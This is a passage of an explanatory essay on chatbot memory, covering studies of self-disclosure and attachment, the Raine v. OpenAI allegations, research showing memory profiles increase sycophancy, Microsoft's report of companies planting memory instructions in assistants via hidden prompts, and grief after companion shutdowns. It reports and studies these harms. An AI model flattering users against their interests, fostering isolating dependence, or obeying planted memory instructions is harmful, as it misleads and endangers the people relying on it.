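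It would also have to be large. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, dependence scores had a standard deviation of 0.73 after the first week. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.73² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 836 people per group, or roughly 2,500 across all three. Adjusting for people's earlier scores would lower that number. To end up with 2,500 people, the researchers would have to recruit about 6,500 at the MIT and OpenAI trial's dropout rate, or about 2,800 at Kirk and colleagues' completion rate of 89%. Since the trial might make some participants dependent, it would also need rules for when to end someone's participation.

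## Whether being remembered makes people disclose more and grow more attached

People can become dependent on a chatbot with a poor memory, but a better memory might strengthen the attachment. Suppose that in July the daughter's chatbot asks how she got through Father's Day. She may feel that it was listening and tell it something she had kept to herself, such as her regret about her last visit to the hospital. The system then has more to bring up in August. If this kept happening, she would disclose more and grow more attached, and the company would have a larger record of her.

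People confide more in chatbots as they come to trust them, according to the review of earlier research in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026). But people also confide more in almost anyone they keep meeting, so it is hard to separate the effect of memory from the effect of repeated contact. Long-term studies are still scarce, according to the same review.

### Ten days with a voice agent

The most detailed study of this process is *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, by Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026). (Sumida also led the *MemUse* diary study.) The team asked 24 university students to talk in English to a voice agent called InteLLA for about five minutes a day over ten days. InteLLA searched the student's earlier conversations at each turn and kept a summary of every session. From the second day, it opened by mentioning something from an earlier conversation.

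After each session, the students rated ten statements from 1 to 7, two each on familiarity, comfort with disclosing, perceived memory, the quality of the conversation, and enjoyment. Perceived memory means how much a user feels remembered, which can differ from what the system has stored. InteLLA had more to draw on every day, but perceived memory showed no upward trend. Only comfort with disclosing rose reliably, by about 0.08 points a session, or roughly 0.7 points from the first day to the tenth.

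The researchers used a lagged analysis to see what might lead to what. It checks whether a student's rating on one measure predicts her rating on another the next day. If a student feels unusually well remembered on Tuesday, for example, the researchers can check whether she is more comfortable disclosing on Wednesday than they would expect from her usual level, her comfort on Tuesday and the general trend over the ten days. Because the analysis compares each student with herself, a habit of rating everything highly can't produce the result.

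Students were more comfortable disclosing after a session in which they had felt better remembered. The coefficient was 0.165, so the rise in comfort was about a sixth as large as the rise in perceived memory. Comfort with disclosing was associated with enjoyment in the same session (coefficient 0.497). The product of the two coefficients, about 0.082 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.155), is the indirect effect, the part of the link between feeling remembered and later enjoyment that runs through disclosure. The direct effect was close to zero (0.005). Sumida and colleagues conclude that memory makes later conversations more enjoyable mainly by helping people open up, and that displaying recall does little by itself.

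Some of the students described something similar in interviews. One said that InteLLA's memory of earlier sessions became a "springboard" for longer conversations. Another stopped trying to build a relationship and treated the sessions "more as speaking practice" after InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and asked the same questions again.

That student's reaction may not be typical. The researchers counted 24 sharp drops from one session to the next in how well students felt remembered, and in 16 of them the rating returned to its earlier level within the ten days.

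### Which way the influence runs

The study is good evidence that feeling remembered and feeling able to disclose are connected over time. It is much weaker evidence that giving an AI a memory causes people to disclose more, because every student had the same memory system. The analysis compared sessions in which students felt more or less remembered, and didn't use any count of what InteLLA had actually recalled.

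Feeling remembered also depended on how the relationship was already going. The researchers tested whether each of the five ratings predicted each of the other four the next time, and found that five of these 20 links were reliable.

| Higher rating in one session | Higher rating in the next | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Perceived memory | 0.343 |
| Familiarity | Perceived memory | 0.290 |
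| Enjoyment | Comfort with disclosing | 0.280 |
| Comfort with disclosing | Perceived memory | 0.268 |
| Perceived memory | Comfort with disclosing | 0.165 |

The link from memory to disclosure is the smallest of the five. It is unlikely to be a chance result of running 20 tests, since its p-value of 0.001 would remain significant after a standard correction for that many. But each test included only two ratings, so this one didn't hold enjoyment constant. A student who enjoyed Tuesday's conversation might, for that reason, both rate InteLLA's memory highly that day and be more open on Wednesday.

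The second half of the chain has a similar problem. Students rated their comfort and enjoyment at the same time, on the same questionnaire, so the analysis can't show that disclosing made the session enjoyable. Enjoying the session could just as easily have made them comfortable.

The wording of the questionnaire makes the result harder to interpret. One of the two statements about memory was that the AI "remembers the content of our past conversations", but the other was that it "understands me", which people can feel even about a stranger. In the students' raw ratings, perceived memory was almost indistinguishable from the quality of the conversation (0.98 on a measure where 1 means that two scales can't be told apart), though day-to-day changes in the two overlapped less. The disclosure scale recorded only how comfortable students felt about discussing personal matters, not whether they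 discussed them.

Sumida and colleagues accept much of this. They describe perceived memory as partly a judgement about the relationship, and suggest that later studies measure emotional attachment. Their closest rating to attachment was enjoyment, which included wanting to talk to InteLLA again, but wanting another five-minute conversation is much weaker than needing a companion.

### The promise of memory

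A better test would vary the memory itself. Kirk and colleagues did this and found that it made no difference to how people rated the model, but those ratings don't show whether people confided more.

Two smaller experiments tested disclosure directly, and in both, memory could discourage it. Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User’s Privacy Disclosure Behavior*, compared health chatbots with and without memory in a study of 84 people. Memory made people less willing to disclose private information, mainly because it made disclosure seem riskier. It did not much reduce the benefit they saw in disclosing.

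For *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 American adults talk to one of two chatbots on two consecutive days. One introduced itself as a friendly stranger and said that forgetting them would help it avoid judging them. The other said it was a companion that would remember what they told it and get to know them. Both asked the same scripted questions, about loneliness and broken relationships on one day and about hobbies and favourite films on the other.

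The order of the topics mattered. Among people asked about loneliness first, those talking to the "stranger" rated their comfort at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for those talking to the "companion". This was their first conversation, so the companion had nothing to remember yet, and the promise to remember was enough to make people less comfortable. Among people who started with hobbies, the difference in comfort disappeared, and after the second session those talking to the companion rated their wish to continue at 5.2, compared with 4.3 for those talking to the stranger. One person who started with hobbies said that "safe/easy" topics had helped them get to know the chatbot before it asked about anything personal.

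None of this changed how honest people said they were, and the two chatbots got answers of statistically similar length. The conversations also lasted only three or four minutes. Still, the experiment shows that being remembered doesn't always encourage people to talk. A person with something painful to say may prefer a listener who will forget it, as people sometimes confide in a stranger on a train.

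The stranger chatbot was also only presented as forgetting. Cox and colleagues logged every message in both groups to fix technical problems and count words, though they didn't inspect what people had written. People were more comfortable because of what they believed the chatbot would remember, even though their messages were recorded either way.

### CareCall in 2022

The strongest evidence that memory makes people disclose more comes from CareCall, an earlier chatbot. It telephoned middle-aged and older people living alone in South Korea once a week to ask about their health. It had no memory until September 2022, when its developers added a program that summarised each call under five topics (health, meals, sleep, pets and places visited) and gave the summary to the model for the next call.

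In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared 66 people who used the version with memory to 81 who used the one without, over their first ten weeks. The memory group made 59 detailed remarks about their health per 100 calls, compared with 27 in the other group. Within the memory group, each additional question that drew on an earlier call was associated with 7.7% more detail per call.

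The transcripts suggest how memory encouraged disclosure. Without memory, CareCall kept asking a man who had had back surgery whether he felt discomfort anywhere, and he kept replying that his back and legs hurt. With memory, it asked another man about the insomnia he had mentioned, and he explained that he had taken sleeping pills for over 30 years because of an old injury. A third man called CareCall an "answering machine" in his fourth call. After it asked about his back pain in the sixth, he began to share more, and by the ninth he had mentioned his psychiatric medication.

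But the study wasn't randomised, and part of its design probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers left out 27 people from the memory group because CareCall had never brought up a memory with them. This presumably removed some of the least talkative people, since someone who answers "fine" to everything gives the software little to remember. The group without memory had no equivalent filter. The two groups also lived in different districts and used CareCall at different times of year, and ChatGPT came out while the second group was taking part.

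Memory also changed what CareCall asked. A question about someone's knee surgery gets a more detailed answer about knees than "How are you feeling?" does. With memory, people made 12 detailed remarks about physical activity per 100 calls instead of 22, perhaps because health took up more of each short call. They still gave more detail overall, but some of the increase may have come from the more specific questions, which would have the same effect in a questionnaire.

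These findings needn't contradict the two experiments in which memory put people off. Cox and colleagues' companion told people that it would remember, whereas CareCall showed that it had remembered by asking a relevant question. An announcement may make people think of the risk, while a good follow-up question may make them think of the benefit. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly, and CareCall's memory also worried some people. One of the nine users whom Jo and colleagues interviewed found the questions about his medication too personal, so he usually just said he was "doing alright". Another didn't want CareCall to remember his illnesses because he disliked being reminded of them. Public officials in these districts monitored recordings of the calls whether or not the chatbot had a memory, but memory made the collection of health information more obvious to users.

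The interviews come closer to showing attachment than the InteLLA study does. One man with few people around him put off errands to be home for the call on Tuesdays at about three. An 81-year-old woman said that even family can't remember everything, and that CareCall felt "more caring than human beings". Being remembered can evidently matter a great deal to lonely people. But Jo and colleagues interviewed only people whose calls used the memory feature, so we can't tell whether those without it looked forward to their calls in the same way. A regular call from anyone may have been welcome. CareCall also ran on a small model that would seem primitive now.

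### Opening up to a companion

People who choose a companion app might respond differently from those a local official signed up for check-up calls. For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI in early 2025, and many said they told their companion more over time. One had begun with "basic things" and shared more personal information as the companion came to seem more human. Several said that its memory, emotional tone and constant presence made the relationship feel meaningful. This sense of being "seen" or "heard" led four of the 15 to share more than they had intended.

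This fits the InteLLA results and is similarly ambiguous. The users credited memory along with friendliness and a consistent personality, so their accounts can't show how much memory contributed by itself. One user was more careful with ChatGPT than with a companion, partly because the companion seemed to have "an identity almost". Chiu and Foote refer to the companions' "perfect memory", but users of the same apps have reported many lapses elsewhere, so the phrase makes more sense as a description of how remembered these users felt.

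They also kept some things from their companions. One man talked about relationships and sex but held back his "deep, deep secrets", and described what he shared as "medium range". Four people used false names. Others withheld photos or their full names, usually because they worried about the company, not the companion. A user can therefore become steadily more open about her feelings while trying to keep anyone from tracing them to her. If memory encourages disclosure, it may then draw out feelings more than identifying details, and Dorri and Zwick think feelings could show where someone is easiest to influence.

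### The claims in Raine v. OpenAI

The most serious claims about memory and attachment come from lawsuits. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the company designed GPT-4o, the model he used, to foster psychological dependency. The first feature they list is "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details". The others are humanlike mannerisms, a heightened tendency to flatter and agree, a habit of prolonging conversations, and constant availability.

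The Raines say that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and that within months it had become his closest confidant. They quote an exchange in which he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, whereas "I've seen it all—the darkest thoughts, the fear, the tenderness." They cite this as part of a pattern of drawing him away from his family. *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of knowing that, without safeguards, a product that remembered past interactions, imitated empathy and flattered its users would endanger vulnerable people.

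The later *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns the death of a user named Alice, makes the related accusation that GPT-4o collected intimate data about users' mental states and relationships and used it "to keep them hooked and engaged". The alleged practice resembles the strategic use of memories that Dorri and Zwick warn about.

These are unproven allegations. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argues that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Even if every allegation in the Raines' complaint is true, Adam encountered all five features together, so his case can't show what memory contributed.

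It is also unclear how much ChatGPT could remember about him from one chat to the next. Its cross-session memory consisted of saved notes until the day before he died, when OpenAI extended it to all past chats. Within a single long conversation, the model could have read much more, but it could also have written "I've seen it all" with very little of his history in its context window. A claim to know someone completely may encourage attachment whether or not the model remembers that person.

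The Raines object to ChatGPT's memory itself, and also allege that OpenAI had ample warning and failed to act on it. They say the memory had recorded Adam's age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline", and that OpenAI's separate monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Giving ChatGPT less memory wouldn't have fixed that failure, and would have removed some of the warning signs.

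## Whether memory makes an AI less truthful or less safe

Suppose that in April, while her father is still alive, the daughter tells the chatbot she thinks he can skip his water tablets on days when his ankles aren't swollen. A week later she asks it how strictly he needs to follow the prescription. If the model remembers her idea, it could take extra care to explain the danger, or it could tell her what she hopes to hear. The second response would be an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If memory encourages sycophancy, it may help a model please users more than it helps it serve their interests.

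### Thirty-eight students and their chat histories

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using the real chat histories of 38 American college students. For two weeks, the students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini, each sending an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation.

The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose cases in which the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile based on that history.

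| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full history, although it contained less information. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the memory from that of the instruction. Some models also became more agreeable after reading long conversations unrelated to the student (by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout), so at least part of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the user.

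Jain and colleagues separately tested whether models mirror a user's political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each described a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students rated how closely each description matched their own politics, from 1 to 4. Having the history made no clear difference on average. But students rated the descriptions as closer to their politics when the model could guess those politics very accurately than when it couldn't guess them at all. The difference was about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

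Political mirroring might grow as memory improves, because it depends on what the model can infer about someone. Telling someone who behaved badly that he did nothing wrong is bad advice. Political mirroring is harder to call a failure, because a description of tax policy can suit a conservative reader and still be accurate.

### Results on newer models

In the broadest follow-up, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. They counted agreement as a failure only when the model should have corrected or qualified what the user said. Adding a short profile of the message's fictional author raised every model's failure rate, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

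A profile of somebody else made little difference, and long unrelated text slightly reduced the failure rate. This contradicts Jain and colleagues' finding about unrelated conversations and suggests that the effect depended on the match between the profile and the question. The effect also shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the two.

The user's manner mattered more than the profile did. Without any profile, models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages when the user signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to disagreement.

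Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects in 13 models. They scored resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding a user profile cut GPT-5.4's score from 76 to 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49 to 1, while adding passages retrieved from old chats barely changed either score. When they reversed the preference stated in a profile, about 95% of replies switched sides. Their score measures how far replies shift towards the user's preferences, so it probably penalises some tailoring that users would welcome. That may explain part of the gap between their results and Meta's.

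They also found that profiles narrowed the advice people got. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options that would have been useful to a particular user when it had no profile, but only 34% when it had one. An adviser who knows someone well should give them better advice, so this is some of the clearest evidence that personal information can work against the user's interests.

The most alarming figure comes from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the median model of 18 failed 97% of the sycophancy scenarios. This doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that made models fail and counted a scenario as failed if any one of a model's three replies was bad. Under that rule, a model that gave a bad reply 30% of the time, independently, would fail about 66% of scenarios (1 − 0.7³).

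Profiles tended to increase sycophancy in these studies, but by different amounts. The studies do not show that the problem is solved in newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed in the first two, but GPT-5.4 did badly in the third. None of the studies included the flagship models of late 2026.

### How a correction gets lost

Most of this research uses invented users with ready-made profiles, although Jain and colleagues used students' chat histories. Real products have to write the memory first, and this step can introduce errors. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, ran them through three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep), and then asked a model a question related to the belief. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched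 to the user's wrong answer.

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. With notes from the memory systems, it switched 41.2% of the time for Mem0, 34.3% for MemOS and 18.1% for Zep. On science and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The likely cause is that the notes leave out the chatbot's corrections. In April, the chatbot may well explain to the daughter why her father shouldn't skip his tablets. A system that saves only her side of the conversation would keep "thinks Dad can skip his tablets when his ankles look normal" and lose the correction. A week later, her mistake would be in the model's context window with nothing to contradict it.

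Other results support this explanation. Zep keeps some of what the assistant said, and its rate was 16% when the assistant had challenged the user and 25% when the assistant had been supportive. Mem0's rate hardly changed (42% and 44%). But when the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation, Mem0's rate fell to 7%, because the correction was in the user's own words.

Notes could also improve answers. When the user had been right and the model wrong, accurate notes led the model to correct 72% to 87% of its moral answers and about 40% of its science answers. But this suggests that the model was following the user's opinion, whether right or wrong, instead of judging it.

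When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said, the sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of recall. They expect such summaries to get worse as the history grows and old claims contradict new ones. Still, much of this sycophancy seems to come from poor note-taking, which companies can fix without giving up memory.

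### Over-personalization

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions about 20 users to test for three kinds of over-personalization, including sycophancy. The first is irrelevance, in which the model brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for. For example, when a user who loves cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, a reply that turned to food blogs would fail. Some questions are written as bait, sounding related to the user's interests when they aren't.

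The second kind, sycophancy, includes accepting a false claim, siding with the user in a moral dispute, and confirming a memory of something that never happened. The third is repetition, in which the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps using the same details.

Hu and colleagues tested six models with four memory systems and found that overall scores were 26% to 61% lower than for the same models without memory. When GPT-4o-mini used Mem0, its score for avoiding irrelevant personal details fell from nearly 100 to about 48, and its score for resisting false facts fell from 81 to 44. Systems that simply searched old conversations usually lowered scores less than more elaborate ones, such as those that build a profile of the user.

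The memory systems often retrieved memories even when none were relevant. The models then gave these memories more than twice as much weight as the question, adjusted for length.

The overall scores combine serious problems with minor ones. About half of the questions test for repetition, and a repetitive answer may be dull but still correct. Some failures also have causes other than memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 out of 100 on rejecting invented memories when it had no memory system.

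Hu and colleagues tested five existing remedies that filter or condense the retrieved memories before the model answers. The stronger ones improved scores by up to 20%, but often reduced the model's recall of things it needed, by up to 8.5%. The gentler ones preserved recall but barely improved scores. Pulipaka and colleagues found a more extreme trade-off. A strict filter that admitted only memories closely resembling the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised the rate at which models failed to properly use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

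Similarity is a poor basis for filtering memories because the daughter's mistaken idea about the tablets closely resembles her question about them. A filter would have to judge whether a memory should influence the answer, as the Reconsider procedure is meant to do.

### Memories planted by outsiders

The memories discussed so far began with something the user said, but outsiders can also try to plant one. Assistants often read text that other people wrote, which may contain an instruction to remember something. If the assistant obeys, it stores the instruction as though it were the user's own preference, which can bias its advice weeks later.

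In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had found more than 50 different prompts of this kind in 60 days. They came from 31 real companies in 14 industries, not from criminal groups. Most of the companies wanted assistants to remember them as a trusted source, and several promoted health or financial services. In Microsoft's fictional example, a finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, and the assistant strongly recommends the company that planted a memory in it weeks before.

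Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded or whether they changed anyone's decisions. Their success varied between assistants and over time, and some no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot.

A successful attempt creates an unusual memory asymmetry, because the assistant remembers something the user never knew, rather than something they forgot. Microsoft advises people to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This works for a list of notes, but a planted preference would be harder to spot in a high-level summary like ChatGPT's. An assistant without cross-session memory could still obey a hidden instruction, but the effect would end with the conversation.

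### Distress that builds over weeks

A system that forgets creates the opposite risk. Suppose the daughter mentions in June that she can't sleep, says in July that she has stopped answering her friends, and asks in August for help giving away her belongings. Each message has an innocent explanation, especially if she is clearing her father's house, but together they are a good reason to ask how she is. A chatbot that doesn't remember the earlier messages will treat the August request as just a question about charity shops.

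Tests that score single replies would miss worsening distress, because each reply could be reasonable on its own. Like some of the behaviours in Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy of relational risks, it may be visible only across many chats. Such tests may be adequate for sycophancy, though. Pulipaka and colleagues got similar failure rates when they placed 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations.

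OpenAI has gradually recognised the problem in its public statements. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that the company had admitted ChatGPT's safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. In *Our commitment to community safety*, the company extends the concern to patterns across separate conversations.

OpenAI currently uses safety summaries, which it describes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for the purpose. ChatGPT can use the notes in later conversations, but only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them separate from ordinary memory and for a limited time.

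In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm scenarios and by 52% in scenarios about harming others. The company doesn't give the starting rates. If these are relative improvements, 39% could mean a rise from 60% to 83%, or from 20% to 28%. A system can also notice danger and still respond badly, as the Raines say happened with their son's flagged messages.

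The loss of privacy is considerable, since these notes contain some of the most sensitive information a person can reveal. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how long the company keeps them, or whether users can read, correct or delete them. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes.

Most of the notes could also be about people who are in no danger. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is at serious risk, and the system writes a note about 90% of those users and 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would write 90 notes about people at risk and 999 about other people, such as crime novelists. About one note in twelve would concern someone in danger. Cox and colleagues' experiment suggests that some people might also feel less comfortable confiding if they knew about the notes.

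### Weighing the risks and testing for both

The evidence that memory increases sycophancy is stronger than the evidence that it helps in a crisis. Several research groups have found increased sycophancy, while the evidence for safety summaries comes from one company's tests. But someone can die if an AI misses a crisis, whereas people can often recover from bad advice.

Companies can reduce one risk without accepting the other. A broad profile of someone's beliefs and preferences encourages an AI to agree with them, but the AI may need only a few facts, with dates, to recognise a crisis. A narrow safety record that expires soon seems worth some loss of privacy, provided outsiders can check that it works. The case for using a broad profile is weaker, at least for questions of fact or morality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a user may need correcting.

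The two kinds of memory may also interact, though none of these studies tested that. A note saying that the daughter believes nobody would miss her could prompt the model to take more care. But if the model responded to the note as GPT-5.2 did to Mem0's notes, it could become more inclined to agree with her.

A fair test of a memory feature would ask the same model the same questions with no memory, the user's own memory, another person's memory, and unrelated text. It would use the product's real memory system, since Bensal and colleagues traced much of the problem to the notes. Users in the test should be right about as often as they are wrong, so that a model can't do well by always following them or always ignoring them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly checks whether an AI agent ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires.

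Sycophancy and the use of helpful memories need separate scores, because an average would hide the models' weaknesses. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro failed to make full use of helpful memories only 4% of the time, but it failed every sycophancy scenario. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate (59%) but failed to make full use of helpful memories 23% of the time.

The test should also include planted memories, to see whether they change later advice and whether users can find them. To measure safety, it would need series of chats spread over simulated weeks. Some series would lead to a crisis, while others would involve ordinary grief or someone writing a novel, so that researchers could count false alarms as well as missed warnings.

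User ratings alone would be a poor measure of success. In three collections of human judgements, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable of two replies slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. A memory feature could therefore earn better ratings by making the model more flattering. Researchers would also have to check whether the advice was correct and what people did with it, such as whether the father kept taking his tablets.

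## What happens when the AI's side of a shared history is lost at once

Users can often remind a chatbot of a detail it has forgotten, but reminders don't help when a company replaces the model, removes a feature or closes the app. The companion they knew may be gone within a day, while they still remember their conversations with it. Researchers call this kind of loss "discontinuation", and it can affect a companion's memories, its personality or the whole companion.

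| What goes | What the user still has | What the AI can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The memories | Her own memory, and perhaps the old chats | Reply in the familiar manner, without the history |
| The personality | Her own memory, and usually the old chats | Use the history, but in an unfamiliar manner |
| The whole companion | Her own memory, and anything she copied | Nothing |

Losing only the memories can be painful. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), one user described a glitch that erased almost everything from a chat with a companion called Lior, who had "no memory left". But personality may matter more. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people thought a change in someone's morals or personality did more to make them a different person than a change in their memories.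 If people judge AI companions the same way, an update that changes a companion's personality but keeps every memory could hurt more than one that erases only the memories.

### Replika without erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

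De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies on attachment to companions and on this kind of change. In the first, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit said they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. In the second, 120 users imagined that seven things had ceased to exist and rated each from 0 to 100 on whether they would mourn it and whether life would have less meaning without it. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The users expected to be about equally disappointed at losing Replika and their favourite app (75 for each), so mourning seems to be more than annoyance at losing something useful. But these users were members of Replika's official forums, and they were predicting their feelings.

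The third study used 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023, which show how people reacted at the time.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Share of posts that were negative | About 25% | About 38% |
| Posts with terms suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts containing "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

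The removal very probably caused the shift, because the forums didn't become more negative in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. It's less clear how much of the reaction was grief. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds as mentioned mental health problems, which suggests that many users were angry customers. But when the researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad, they found 40 in which users attributed their sadness to losing their Replika completely.

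In the fourth study, an experiment, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original. The table shows how much they expected to mourn.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
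| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

People mourned a cold companion less when they had the option to return, but still far more than they mourned an unchanged one. The option also made people mourn slightly more when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

In the last study, people expected to mourn somewhat even when an update improved their companion. Mourning scores were 21 for a companion that understood language better, compared with 14 for one that stayed the same, and 40 for one that had become capable enough to love more than 600 other users at the same time. None of these imagined updates erased any memories, so people evidently expect to grieve even for a companion that keeps its memories.

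### Soulmate, Doubao and Qwen

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* One user, Mike, said losing his companion Anne felt like "losing the love of my life". He and the other users knew their companions weren't real people, but said their feelings about the connection were real.

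Banks surveyed 60 users of Soulmate about its closure. A few were disappointed and others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) adds that users moved between seeing the closure as the end of a product, a breakup and a death, and that some organised digital funerals. Banks worries that users may go through deep grief without support if other people don't recognise the loss as real.

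A much larger shutdown came on 15 July 2026, when new Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen ended their companion features that day, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. Doubao alone had hosted over 8 million customised characters in 2024, though not all were companions, and some users wrote stories with their characters.

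*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"; 姜, 2026) describes a restaurant owner whose AI companion said one evening that he wanted her beef stew. She told him to wait until she got home, but the app replied that the character no longer existed. She put down her phone and went out. Since then she has told nobody about the relationship, but at night she reads the old chats until she falls asleep.

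### GPT-4o, removed twice

The best-known loss happened on ChatGPT, which isn't a companion app. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). GPT-5 could use the same saved notes, but it replied in a different style.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts up to August 2025 from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 27,000 members. Their software grouped about 250 of these under coping with updates and loss. Around 70 of those described something like a bereavement, often over the move to GPT-5. "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5", one person wrote. Another said that GPT-5 had denied being the same companion and refused to pretend. A third had applied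 for a 13-hour shift to pay for access to GPT-4o.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced this 15 days earlier, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose it, the share among subscribers was higher. OpenAI also said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had helped it improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT only 26 days after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In November, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that users were mourning another model. People who become attached to one version of ChatGPT will probably lose it.

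Developers can still build GPT-4o into their own software, but OpenAI has scheduled the earliest version to end on 23 October 2026 and the remaining text versions to end on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January date, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI doesn't explain why the notice was shorter.

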